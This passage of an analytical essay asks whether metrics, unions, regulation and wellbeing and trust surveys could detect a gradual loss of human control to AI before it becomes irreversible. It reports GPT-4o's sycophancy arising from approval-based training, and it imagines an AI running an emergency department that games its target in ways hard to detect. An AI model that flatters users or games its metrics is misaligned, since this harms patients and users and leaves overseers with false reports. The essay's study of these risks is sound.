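| Writers' AI rules | Studios; producers outside the contract | Probably small, but rising if AI scripts improve | Weak so far |
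| City bans on facial recognition | Police, who have no commercial rivals | Possibly unsolved crimes | Weak on competition, better on evasion |
| Italy's ChatGPT order | Rival AI services; developers abroad | Four weeks of lost service; a brief fall in coding | Weak, because it was short |
| EU bans on certain uses | Sellers of those systems | Small for most companies | Weak |
| EU high-risk duties | Companies with less paperwork and oversight | Not yet due in full | None until they apply |
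| California's firing rule | Employers that would automate dismissals | A manager's time | Very weak |
| White House accord | Any signatory that ignored it | Unknown | None yet |

The dockworkers' terms are the clearest case of people accepting a competitive disadvantage for years. Employers wanted to automate, knew the equipment worked, and had rivals using it, but they still accepted the ban on full automation twice. How much they gave up depends on how much full automation would have saved them. They also faced a union that could close every major port from Maine to Texas.

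This case counts against a simple version of the stopgap prediction, in which whoever resists automation soon loses out. But the union can close the ports because they still need dockworkers, and nobody yet knows whether the limit on automation would last if the union lost that power.

Most of the other limits also depend on leverage. OpenAI complied with Italy's order because the authority could threaten fines and keep it out of a national market. That leverage requires a government willing to use it and a market large enough that companies don't want to lose it. It might last longer than a union's because it doesn't depend on anyone's labour. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments will become less willing to use this power as they come to rely on AI companies for revenue and growth.

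Both union contracts expire in 2030, the writers' on 1 May and the dockworkers' on 30 September. If AI can write scripts that audiences pay for by then, the studios will have a real reason to demand that the writers give up their limits on AI. Renewal of those limits without a large payment in return would be the first good evidence that they can withstand competition. If the unions instead gave up their limits for money, as dockworkers did when containers arrived, members might stay prosperous but would have less say over how the work is done.

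## Do optimized metrics keep tracking welfare?

Unions and regulators can act only on harm that somebody has noticed. In Christiano's account, harm gets harder to notice over time because metrics keep improving after they stop reflecting what people want. Researchers can check for this with a held-out measure, meaning one other than the metric being optimized. For example, if hospitals are under pressure to cut waiting times, researchers can check whether fewer patients die.

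The test is whether optimizing the proxy metric harder makes the held-out measure better than it would otherwise have been. It isn't enough for both to improve over the same years, since welfare may have risen for other reasons.

### A metric that works until it doesn't

Suppose a company chooses among many options. Each has a true value to customers (the goal) and a score (the proxy metric), which equals the goal plus an unrelated error. Goal and error both follow a bell curve centred on zero. The goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. Variance measures spread, and its square root is the standard deviation (SD), a typical distance from the average. The expected value of an option is then

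expected goal = score × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 × score

Each extra point on the score adds an average of 0.8 points to the goal, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 points at a score of 1 to 1 point at a score of 5. This is Goodhart drift, but it is harmless because a higher score still means a better option.

Now suppose the error has almost the same variance but much heavier tails, so extreme errors are more common. The error's SD is 0.4 for 99 options in 100 and 3 for the remaining one.

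| Score | Expected goal, bell-curve error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.58 |

Up to a score of 3, the two metrics are almost equally good. Above that, the heavy-tailed one becomes worse than useless, because about 98% of the options that score 5 come from the small group with large errors. The company would have to try about 230 options to expect one score above 3, and only about 1,750 to expect one above 5.

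A metric's good record under moderate optimization pressure is therefore weak evidence that it will keep tracking welfare under stronger pressure. The example also understates the problem by treating errors as accidental, when people who gain from a high score may produce them on purpose.

### The four-hour target

In December 2004 England began requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. By 2011 a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who waited too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Departments installed software that tracked every wait, and one medical student complained that staff knew patients by their waiting time rather than by name or illness.

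Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that the four-hour target reduced deaths, even though such a target seems likely to cause Goodhart drift. They studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no ordinary comparison group because the target applied to every hospital at once and no good data existed from before it. Instead they used a large spike in the number of patients who left the department just before the four-hour mark. They fitted a smooth curve to waits that the target probably hadn't affected, those under 180 minutes or over 400, to estimate how long everyone else would have waited without it. They then compared deaths among patients who left shortly before the deadline with the deaths expected for the same mix of patients.

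The target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average. Deaths within 30 days fell by about 14%, or roughly four per 1,000 affected patients. The reduction after a year was smaller in percentage terms, at about 3%, mainly because many more of these patients would have died by then anyway.

Doctors gamed the target. The share of affected patients they admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, but inpatient treatment did not increase significantly. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders to stop the clock, and they added about 5% to the cost of care. Outright falsification was apparently rare. Frequently inventing times would have made some final digits too common, but fewer than 1% of records looked wrong when tested for this.

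Gruber and colleagues think shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved the lives. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most, but larger increases in admissions weren't linked to larger falls in deaths. They caution in a VoxEU column that these comparisons between groups are not causal evidence. A separate study of over five million patients in England found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

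The estimate would be too high if doctors had hurried along patients who were likely to survive anyway. The patients they hurried were similar to the rest in age and predicted risk of death, but had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate covers only the effect of the deadline in hospitals that had already reorganized around it, not the effect of the whole policy. Gruber and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2023 with the same main figures.

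Fines depended on waiting times, not deaths, so mortality is a fair held-out measure. The result shows that people can game a metric and still do a lot of good by pursuing it, which is good evidence against the view that a high-stakes target must eventually defeat its own purpose.

### Test scores and earnings

Test scores raise the same worry, because they are much easier to measure than a good education. A teacher's "value-added" is the average gain in pupils' test scores, adjusted for differences between pupils. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked school and tax records for more than a million American children. Pupils whose teachers had high value-added were more likely to go to college, earned more as adults, and were less likely to have children as teenagers.

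The 2011 version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, estimated that having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year raises earnings at age 28 by about 1%. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime income by more than $250,000 in present value, or over $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25.

Some critics doubt that the statistics fully separate a teacher's effect from differences between the pupils. Chetty and colleagues have published replies to the economist Jesse Rothstein and others, and have discussed an American Statistical Association statement on value-added. But even if Chetty and colleagues are right about the size of the effect, the study is a weak test of Goodhart drift. Most of the data come from before No Child Left Behind, a 2002 law that penalized American schools for low scores, so teachers had less reason to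 drill pupils for the test at the expense of other things.

The study therefore shows that test scores were a good proxy before anyone tried very hard to raise them. Repeating it with pupils who went to school after the law would be much more informative. If a teacher one standard deviation better now raised earnings by 0.5% instead of 1%, higher scores would be worth half as much to pupils as before.

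### GDP and a broader measure

GDP per person is probably the best-known proxy metric for a country's welfare. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) compares it with a measure that combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. France's welfare on this measure is the share of American consumption at which living as a random American would be as attractive as living as a random person in France. In 2005 France's GDP per person was 67% of the US figure, and its consumption per person was 60%. But the French lived longer, worked less and had less inequality, which brought France's welfare to 92% of the US level.

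GDP tracked welfare closely overall, with a correlation of 0.98 across 13 countries. For growth over time, which is closer to the held-out test, the correlation was 0.97 across nine countries. That figure depends heavily on Russia, where income and welfare both grew by more than 8% a year. Without Russia, the growth rates that Jones and Klenow report give a correlation of about 0.87.

GDP and the welfare measure are correlated partly because both include consumption, which makes up much of GDP. The comparison also spans countries from Malawi, with about 1% of US income, to the United States itself, and almost any two measures of living standards would be highly correlated over such a range. Even so, a typical country's welfare differed from its income by about 35%.

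The welfare measure has gaps. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* notes that its results depend on the model's assumptions, although the results held up when Jones and Klenow varied those assumptions. In an online appendix, Jones and Klenow say the measure assumes that leisure and mortality at each age stay fixed, which makes it less suitable for studying a period of rapid change. The measure also leaves out illness, public safety and the environment, and *Air quality in welfare accounting* finds that omitting the environment can substantially overstate or understate a country's welfare.

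The measure's most important omission for gradual loss of control is political freedom. People could lose nearly all their influence over the state without any change in the measure's score. In relative disempowerment, GDP and this measure could rise together for decades, so the close match between them is very weak evidence against the scenario.

### Feeds that algorithms rank

Social media companies optimize much faster than hospitals or governments can. Their algorithms choose posts for each user by predicting engagement, such as whether the user will reply, share or linger.

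*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested one of these algorithms on 806 Twitter users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts in random order, saying how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

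Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Users' stated preferences are a reasonable held-out measure, and by that measure the ranked feed had almost no advantage.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such posts, all posts | 0.06 SD higher |
| Users want to see such posts, political posts | 0.18 SD lower |
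| Anger in posts, all posts | 0.47 SD higher |
| Anger in posts, political posts | 0.75 SD higher |
| Users' feelings about political opponents after reading | 0.17 SD worse |

For politics, the proxy metric and the goal moved in opposite directions. This is the clearest evidence of Goodhart drift among these cases, but the harm may not last. Milli and colleagues measured only one moment, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps. But a snapshot also misses changes in what people write. If people learn to write what the algorithm rewards, the most recent posts get angrier too, and the comparison understates the harm.

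Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So a held-out measure can have flaws that matter only once someone optimizes it. The researchers got better results when they broke ties between equally liked posts in favor of the less hostile post.

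### Leaving the platforms

A broader test is whether people feel better without the product. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Before the 2020 US election, they offered to pay a random 27% of them to stay off it for six weeks, and paid the others to stay off for only the first week.

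Those who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small compared with those of psychological interventions, which improve emotional state by 0.27 SD on average.

Time on the platform was therefore a slightly misleading guide to how its users felt. Participants wanted to be paid to leave, but on average they felt a little better after leaving. They may still have valued things the index doesn't cover, such as news or contact with friends.

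The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from optimization, since participants gave up the whole platform, not just its ranking. Participants who quit Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and those who quit Instagram spent all of it that way. If those apps also compete for attention, the experiment mostly compared one optimized product with another. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication.

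### Chatbots and their users

AI companies can easily measure usage and approval, but relying on approval has already misled one of them. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Few studies compare these metrics with how users fare months later.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, which a company would count as success. But those who stayed highly engaged had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which explained most of the difference in wellbeing.

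The associations were small. Being one SD more engaged at the start was associated, through continued engagement, with wellbeing about 0.02 to 0.03 SD lower a year later. The researchers measured later engagement, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who had lost touch with friends might well turn to a chatbot. Another reason for caution is that when Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results were biased in unpredictable directions.

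Randomized trials avoid this problem, but so far they have been short. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users felt more desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

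*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) is more relevant because it varied the behaviour that draws people in, adjusting a model's internal activity so that it sought a bond with the user more or less strongly. Engagement and attachment were highest at a moderate setting, and the strongest setting put people off. People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, but the appeal faded with repeated exposure, while they grew to like versions that avoided a relationship. A company that compared the versions for a day could therefore choose the one its users would come to like less.

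Engagement drops at the strongest setting, which suggests that the market puts some limit on how far companies will go. But that limit is where engagement is highest, which may be well past the point where users are best off.

Even a later survey could miss some harms. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that users who pick up a false belief from a chatbot may not realize it, in which case they have no reason to report a problem. A held-out measure of this harm would have to check people's beliefs against the facts.

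### Would the hospital result survive stronger optimization?

The four-hour target is the only one of the three apparent successes in which people worked hard to improve a metric and researchers then measured the effects. Several features of the case probably contributed to its apparent success.

Seriously ill patients do better when doctors treat them sooner, so meeting the target honestly also served the goal. Crowded wards limited the main way of gaming the target, which was to admit extra patients. Doctors also had their own goals, and would treat someone with a knife wound immediately regardless of the target. Outsiders could check the results because the death records came from the national statistics office. The government could also adjust the pressure on hospitals, and it lowered the target from 98% to 95% in 2010 and cut the fine from $300 to $170 in 2015.

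Feeds have few of these features. Engagement is only loosely connected to what users value, and the algorithm has no goals beyond those its designers score. Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. Milli and colleagues needed participants to install a browser extension, and Allcott and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation.

Suppose a hospital gave an AI system control of its emergency department and scored it only on the four-hour target. At first it might do better than people, by finding idle scanners and predicting which patients will need a bed. These would be real improvements, and deaths should fall. But once nobody waits longer than care requires, the only way to raise the score is to game it, and a capable system might find methods that take less effort than a placeholder admission and are harder to spot. If doctors no longer made the decisions, their other goals would no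 longer limit the gaming.

The hospital could also score the system on deaths, and AI might make it cheaper to link and audit records. That would help with any harm someone can measure. But mortality would then no longer be a held-out measure, and the hospital would need another, such as how well patients can walk or work a year later.

The known successes also come from areas with a good held-out measure, such as government death records or tax records of earnings. Christiano worries mainly about goals that have no such records. He also expects metrics to work well at first, so success under today's optimization pressure is likely whether or not he is right.

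A company could produce more convincing evidence by randomly assigning users to versions of a product that optimize engagement to different degrees, including one that doesn't optimize it at all, and following them for at least a year. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) uses suitable measures, recording daily time with a chatbot alongside loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Facebook's 0.06 SD, the company would need about 4,400 people in each group.

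It would count against the scenarios if users of the most heavily optimized version were better off than other users, and remained so after the company switched to a more capable AI model. Outside researchers would have to choose the held-out measure and keep it secret until the end, because the company could start optimizing that measure too if it knew which one it was.

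## Could wellbeing and trust surveys detect a slow decline?

Companies have little reason to optimize the answers people give to a national wellbeing survey, so these surveys come close to a held-out measure for a whole population. The main doubt is whether they are precise enough. If wellbeing falls at all in the gradual scenarios, it falls slowly, and a survey of a thousand people can miss a decline that slow for more than a decade.

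### How small a change a survey can find

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest change a survey would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a comparison of average answers in two waves of a survey, it is

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(2 × design effect ÷ sample size)

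SD is the standard deviation of individual answers. The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. An observed change must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold. The design effect adjusts for real samples being less informative than simple random ones, for example because pollsters give extra weight to groups they had trouble reaching.

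Suppose 1,000 people a year rate their lives from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 and a design effect of 1.5. The minimum detectable effect is then 0.31 points. If average wellbeing fell by 0.02 points a year, it would take more than 15 years to fall that far.

Fitting a straight line through every year's average is more efficient than comparing two waves. The standard error of the line's slope is

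s ÷ √(T × (T² − 1) ÷ 12)

where T is the number of annual waves and s is the typical error in one year's average, here 0.077. The fall becomes detectable when 0.02 is at least 2.8 times this standard error, which takes 12 waves.

Recessions, pandemics and elections also move a country's average from year to year. If these shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, s rises to √(0.077² + 0.1²), or about 0.126, and detection takes 16 waves. Larger samples then help little, because they don't reduce the shocks.

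| People surveyed each year | Annual waves needed, no national shocks | Annual waves needed, shocks with an SD of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 14 |

When yearly shocks are included, a sample a hundred times larger would reveal the decline only two years sooner. These figures also assume that each year's shock is unrelated to the last. If half of each shock carried over into the following year, the survey of 1,000 people would need 20 waves to detect the decline.

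If a decline began in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the 12th annual survey wave would come in 2034 and the 16th in 2038.

### The surveys that exist

The Gallup World Poll asks people in most countries to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2024) lists 1,005 American interviews in 2023, with a design effect of 1.74, and 1,000 British ones, with a design effect of 1.49. The American interviews are therefore about as informative as 578 from a simple random sample. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, the smallest change between two years that the poll could reliably detect is 0.33 points in the United States and 0.31 in the United Kingdom. Gallup's design effects account only for weighting. Where interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring households, neighbours' answers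 may be similar, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

Pooling several years of surveys makes a slow decline easier to detect. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, compares average ladder scores in 2023–2025 with those in 2006–2010. If Gallup had surveyed Americans every year with its 2023 design, this comparison could detect a change as small as 0.17 points, or 0.27 with the assumed national shocks. A fall of 0.02 points a year would total 0.32 over the 16 years between the midpoints of the two periods, so the comparison would probably detect it.

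Among 136 countries, Helliwell and colleagues found that happiness had risen significantly in 79 and fallen significantly in 41. Most Western industrial countries had become less happy, with significant falls in 15 and significant rises in only four. In 2023–2025 the United States averaged 6.816 and the United Kingdom 6.694. The smallest significant fall in any country was 0.11 points, but a survey with a significance threshold of 0.11 points would miss a true fall of that size about half the time.

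Other changes could also easily hide a slow decline in these results. Over the same period, 21 countries gained a point or more, while eight, mostly in or near major conflicts, lost more than a point. Those changes are at least three times the hypothetical fall of 0.32.

The UK's Office for National Statistics has asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 since 2011. It surveys well over 100,000 people a year, enough to detect a change of about 0.03 points between two years. Average life satisfaction fell from about 7.7 before the COVID-19 pandemic to about 7.4 in the year to March 2021, and was still about 7.45 two years later. The survey measures a sudden fall like this very well, but such large shocks make a slow trend harder to see, so the large sample does little to help detect one.

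Trust changes slowly enough to be a useful comparison. Since 1972, the US General Social Survey has asked Americans whether most people can be trusted. About 46% said yes in 1972 and about 34% in 2018, a fall of roughly 0.26 percentage points a year. A typical wave has about 3,000 respondents. If 35% of people trust others and the design effect is 1.5, the smallest change that could be reliably detected between two waves is 4.2 percentage points, which would take 16 years at that rate. Fitting a line through every wave would detect the decline after eight waves, which cover 14 years because the survey normally takes place every two years.

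Surveys can detect a slow decline, as this one did, but it took a long time. Trust also began to fall decades before modern AI, so researchers looking for an effect of AI would need to show that the decline had sped up, which is harder than showing that there is a decline.

### Errors that larger samples don't fix

Sampling error shrinks as a survey grows, but a bias in the questions doesn't. A constant bias does little harm to a trend because it affects every year equally, but a bias that changes partway through can distort the trend.

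The economist Angus Deaton found, in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, that asking people about politics before the ladder question lowered their average score by about 0.6 of a rung, roughly as much as the score had fallen during 2008. His data came from Gallup, which telephoned 1,000 Americans a day from January 2008 and completed about a million interviews in three years. Gallup asked about politics first because 2008 was an election year. In early 2009 its analysts noticed that people who got the political questions gave lower ladder scores. By then Gallup was omitting those questions for a random half of respondents, so Deaton could measure the effect.

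On 6 April 2009 Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking people whether they were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap shrank to less than 0.1 of a rung, and later disappeared when Gallup cut the political questions to one. But the change in questions alone made the average for the whole sample jump that April. In the uncorrected data, Americans seemed to have more than recovered from the crisis by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. After Deaton's corrections, they hadn't fully recovered by the end of 2010.

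An error of 0.6 points would hide 30 years of decline at 0.02 points a year, and even the remaining 0.1 would hide five years. The effect also reached later questions. About 16 questions after the ladder, people who had been thinking about politics were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living.

Questions about trust may be at least as sensitive. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, which also uses daily Gallup data, concludes that a survey's wording and mix of questions can prompt partisan answers to seemingly apolitical questions. If AI became a party issue, people's stated trust in institutions that use it might rise or fall with each election.

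A change in survey method can have a similar effect, because people often give more positive answers to an interviewer than to a screen. The General Social Survey moved most of its interviews from people's homes to the web in 2021, which makes its trust figures before and after harder to compare. Gallup's 2023 American sample had 805 telephone interviews and 200 web responses. If web respondents rated their lives half a point lower than telephone respondents with the same quality of life, including them would lower the national average by 0.1 points. One year's data would not reliably reveal this gap, because the minimum detectable difference between groups of this size is 0.58 points. Randomly assigning people to telephone or web for several years would help.

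Blanchflower's *Is The Gallup World Poll Reliable?* points out that timing matters too. Gallup interviewed its 2008 American sample in August, a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In Europe, the ladder score rose in 2008 and again in 2020, during crises that lowered wellbeing in most other surveys. Blanchflower concluded that the poll was unreliable.

Gallup researchers Jonathan Rothwell and Rajesh Srinivasan replied in *A Debate on the Strengths, Limitations, Uses and Misuses of the Gallup World Poll*, which also includes Blanchflower's response. They report that the time of year changes the share of people who are "thriving" by at most 1.7 percentage points worldwide. In the United States, that share fell from 66% in 2007 to 61% in 2008 and 57% in 2009. With a sample like the one from 2023, the one-year fall to 61% would not be statistically significant, but the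 two-year fall to 57% would be. The poll can therefore detect a severe crisis, but it may take an extra year to do so.

The two sides agree more about small groups. Gallup interviewed only 33 young American women in 2021 and 69 in 2022, so it could reliably detect only changes of about 1.6 points or more between those years. Rothwell and Srinivasan reply that researchers can pool years, and that 143 young people per period are enough to detect a 16-point fall in the share who are thriving. With the 2023 design effect, researchers would need about 250, still well below the 470 and 561 Gallup had for the periods Rothwell and Srinivasan compared. In his response, Blanchflower called the poll "pathbreaking" in many respects but thought it poorly suited to detecting serious mental distress. Among Americans who put themselves on rung 3 or lower, 48% said they had felt enjoyment the day before.

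### What a point on the scale means

People may also change how they use the scale. The top rung of the ladder is the best possible life "for you", so it depends on what someone thinks is possible. If AI made luxuries cheap and raised expectations, people might give lower scores without being worse off. The opposite error would be more troubling in a gradual loss of control. People who had stopped expecting to influence their working lives or their government might compare their lives with a more modest ideal and give the same score as before.

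Deaton takes seriously the related problem of adaptation. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen argued that people can learn to take pleasure in small mercies, which doesn't make their deprivation any less real. During the financial crisis, Americans' reported emotions had largely recovered by the middle of 2010, although incomes and employment had not. People would have much longer to adapt to a decline that took decades.

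Surveys could partly check for falling standards by asking people each year to rate the same descriptions of fictional lives. If people began to give higher scores to the description of someone with no say at work, their standards would probably have dropped. But the descriptions would have to cover influence as well as comfort, or the surveys could miss a drop in how much influence people expect.

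The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raise a more basic objection, which Helliwell and colleagues discuss in a note. An average makes sense only if every step on the ladder is the same size. Suppose that one year half the population answers 5 and half answers 9, for an average of 7. Years later, 90% answer 7 and 10% answer 6, so the average is 6.9 and wellbeing seems to have fallen. But if a life rated 5 would be a 4 on a scale with equal steps, the earlier average was only 6.5, and wellbeing has risen.

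Helliwell and colleagues cite several studies that conclude the steps are roughly equal. If so, the average is a reasonable guide. The objection is strongest when the reported change is tiny and the spread of answers has also changed, both of which are likely in a slow decline that affects some people more than others. Survey organizations could reduce the problem by publishing the share of people on each rung. A fall in the average would be more convincing if the share of people at or below each rung from 0 to 9 had also grown, because the average would then fall whatever the step sizes. Even this wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks that people on the same rung can differ widely in wellbeing.

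### Workers in jobs exposed to AI

Researchers can compare people who have more contact with AI with people who have less, instead of waiting for a national trend. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, did this with German surveys that followed the same people between 2000 and 2020. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI, then compared changes in wellbeing between exposed and unexposed workers. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of shocks that hit both groups equally, such as a recession across all occupations. It therefore avoids much of the noise that makes national trends slow to interpret.

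The two groups had followed similar trends before AI became widely available, which makes the comparison more credible. Giuntella and colleagues found no sizeable negative effect on wellbeing or mental health afterwards. Exposed workers' health and their satisfaction with it seem to have improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding.

*Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*, a 2023 working paper by the same researchers, classified people by their first occupation. This is sensible because someone who left an exposed job because of AI could otherwise drop out of the exposed group, and that group's results would miss the harm to them. A summary by IZA, the German labour institute that published the working paper, was less reassuring in tone than the later article and called for retraining and support to limit possible harm to workers.

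"No sizeable effect" is weaker than "no effect", and how much weaker depends on the confidence interval, the range of effects that the data don't rule out. An invented estimate of −0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.08, would rule out a loss of 0.3 points, about what two waves of Gallup's survey could detect. But it wouldn't rule out a loss of 0.1, which is five years of the hypothetical decline. An interval from −0.03 to 0.01 would be far more reassuring, even though its midpoint is nearly the same.

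The German result is moderate evidence that the AI in use up to 2020 did not badly harm the workers most exposed to it. But the data end two years before ChatGPT, when AI mostly classified, predicted and recommended, so they are only weak evidence about systems that can do most of an office job.

Because the method compares occupations, it also can't detect harm that affects all of them equally, and this limitation matters more for gradual loss of control. If AI weakened everyone's influence over politics or culture equally, exposed and unexposed workers would be worse off by the same amount, and the estimated effect would be zero.

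### When a flat trend is informative

A survey that shows no decline is evidence of no decline only if it would probably have detected a real one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that wellbeing is falling by 0.02 points a year and an 80% chance that it has no trend. They follow the survey of 1,000 people described earlier, with national shocks, and it never shows a statistically significant fall.

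| Annual waves so far | Chance of finding the fall if it is real | Estimate after no significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 19% |
| 10 | 30% | 15% |
| 16 | 83% | 4% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.4% |

Five years of flat survey results should barely change anyone's mind about whether a slow decline is happening, while twenty years should nearly settle the question. If the estimated slope were zero after five waves, its confidence interval would still include a fall of almost 0.08 a year. After 16 waves, the interval would exclude a fall of 0.02 a year but not one of 0.01. Anyone citing a flat trend as reassurance should therefore first say how fast a decline would have to be to worry them.

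Economic growth can also keep scores flat by offsetting a decline from other causes. Deaton reports that, across countries, an increase of one in the natural logarithm of GDP per person goes with a ladder score 0.84 points higher. If the same relationship held over time, growth of 2.4% a year in GDP per person would cancel a decline of 0.02 points a year. Helliwell and colleagues estimate a much weaker link with income, 0.297 points, when they hold health, social support and several other factors constant. On that estimate, growth would have to be nearly 7% a year. Economists have long disputed whether growth raises wellbeing over time at all, so researchers can't simply subtract its effect and treat the remainder as the effect of AI.

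Averages can also hide severe harm to a minority. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average ladder score as much as the political questions did. This implies that unemployment lowers a person's score by about 0.8 of a rung. If AI put another 10% of adults out of work, that would directly lower the national average by only 0.08 of a rung, about a quarter of the smallest change that two survey waves of 1,000 people could detect. The problem would show up in unemployment figures long before it showed up in ladder scores.

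Even a perfectly measured flat trend in wellbeing would count only against scenarios in which wellbeing falls, since people can grow more prosperous while they lose influence. Gallup already asks a more relevant question, whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. If 80% of Americans said yes, the poll could detect a change of about 6.6 percentage points between two years, or 3.8 between two three-year averages. But someone can be satisfied with their personal freedom and have no influence over the state. A question about whether ordinary people can change what the government does would be a better test, particularly if researchers compared the answers with how often public opinion changed policy.

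Trust is harder to interpret than wellbeing because neither a rise nor a fall is clearly good. People might trust institutions less because they had lost control of them, or because they had learned about real failures and were about to fix them. High trust would be reassuring only if the institutions deserved it, since contented users who no longer checked an AI system's decisions would also report high trust.

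### A decline with no agreed cause

The fall in young people's wellbeing shows what could happen after a survey finds a decline. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, the average ladder score of people under 25 fell by 0.96 points in the United States, 1.14 in Canada and 0.59 in the United Kingdom. The US fall is too large to be sampling error, because pooled samples of about 500 young people per period are enough to detect a change of roughly half a point.

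Researchers still disagree about the cause. Social media is one of the main proposed explanations, and Helliwell and colleagues found that heavy users tended to be less satisfied with life, especially girls. But 15-year-olds spent similar amounts of time on social media in most parts of the world. Young people's wellbeing, however, had fallen mainly in Western countries and had risen in 85 of the 136 countries studied. In Latin America, both social media use and wellbeing were high. Helliwell and colleagues concluded that differences in use could not explain the large falls, and that much depended on the type of platform and the society around it.

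The effect of AI would be harder to isolate. AI is spreading through work, education, government and social media at once, and it arrived while young people's wellbeing was already falling. If the fall continued, proponents of gradual loss-of-control scenarios could blame AI while critics blamed the earlier causes, and the national trend would fit both explanations.

Experiments can separate the effects of a single product from other causes, as in the studies that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram. Researchers could also compare regions or employers that adopted the same AI system at different times for reasons unrelated to how people there were faring. If wellbeing or a sense of influence fell after each introduction, and recovered where the system was withdrawn, AI would be a likely cause. Such comparisons would still miss effects that spread to everyone, and the slow national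 surveys may be the only evidence of those. If an annual survey added a question about influence in 2027, it would not have 16 waves of answers until 2042.

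## Which observations could arrive before irreversibility

A survey that takes 16 years to detect a slow decline is useful only if people can still reverse the decline by then. That depends on how the loss of control becomes irreversible, and the gradual scenarios are vague about this.

### Thresholds and rising costs

The point of irreversibility is the time after which humans could no longer regain control without more sacrifice than they could bear. Regaining control might stay easy for years and then suddenly become much harder, for instance when the last employee who knew how to do a job retires. Or it might get a little harder each year until it requires more sacrifice than people will accept. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, makes a similar distinction between path dependence, which makes some options harder to pursue, and lock-in, which rules them out.

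Suppose that handing an agency's work back to people would cost 5% of its annual budget today, and that this cost grows by 15% a year. The change would become irreversible in 16 to 17 years if the agency could afford to spend half its budget on reversing it, or in about 21 years if it could spend the whole budget. The date therefore depends partly on how much people would be willing to spend. Anyone who measured the cost regularly would have warning, because the cost would double in the first five years. If the cost instead jumped suddenly at some threshold, the measurements would stay near 5% until the agency could no longer afford to reverse the change.

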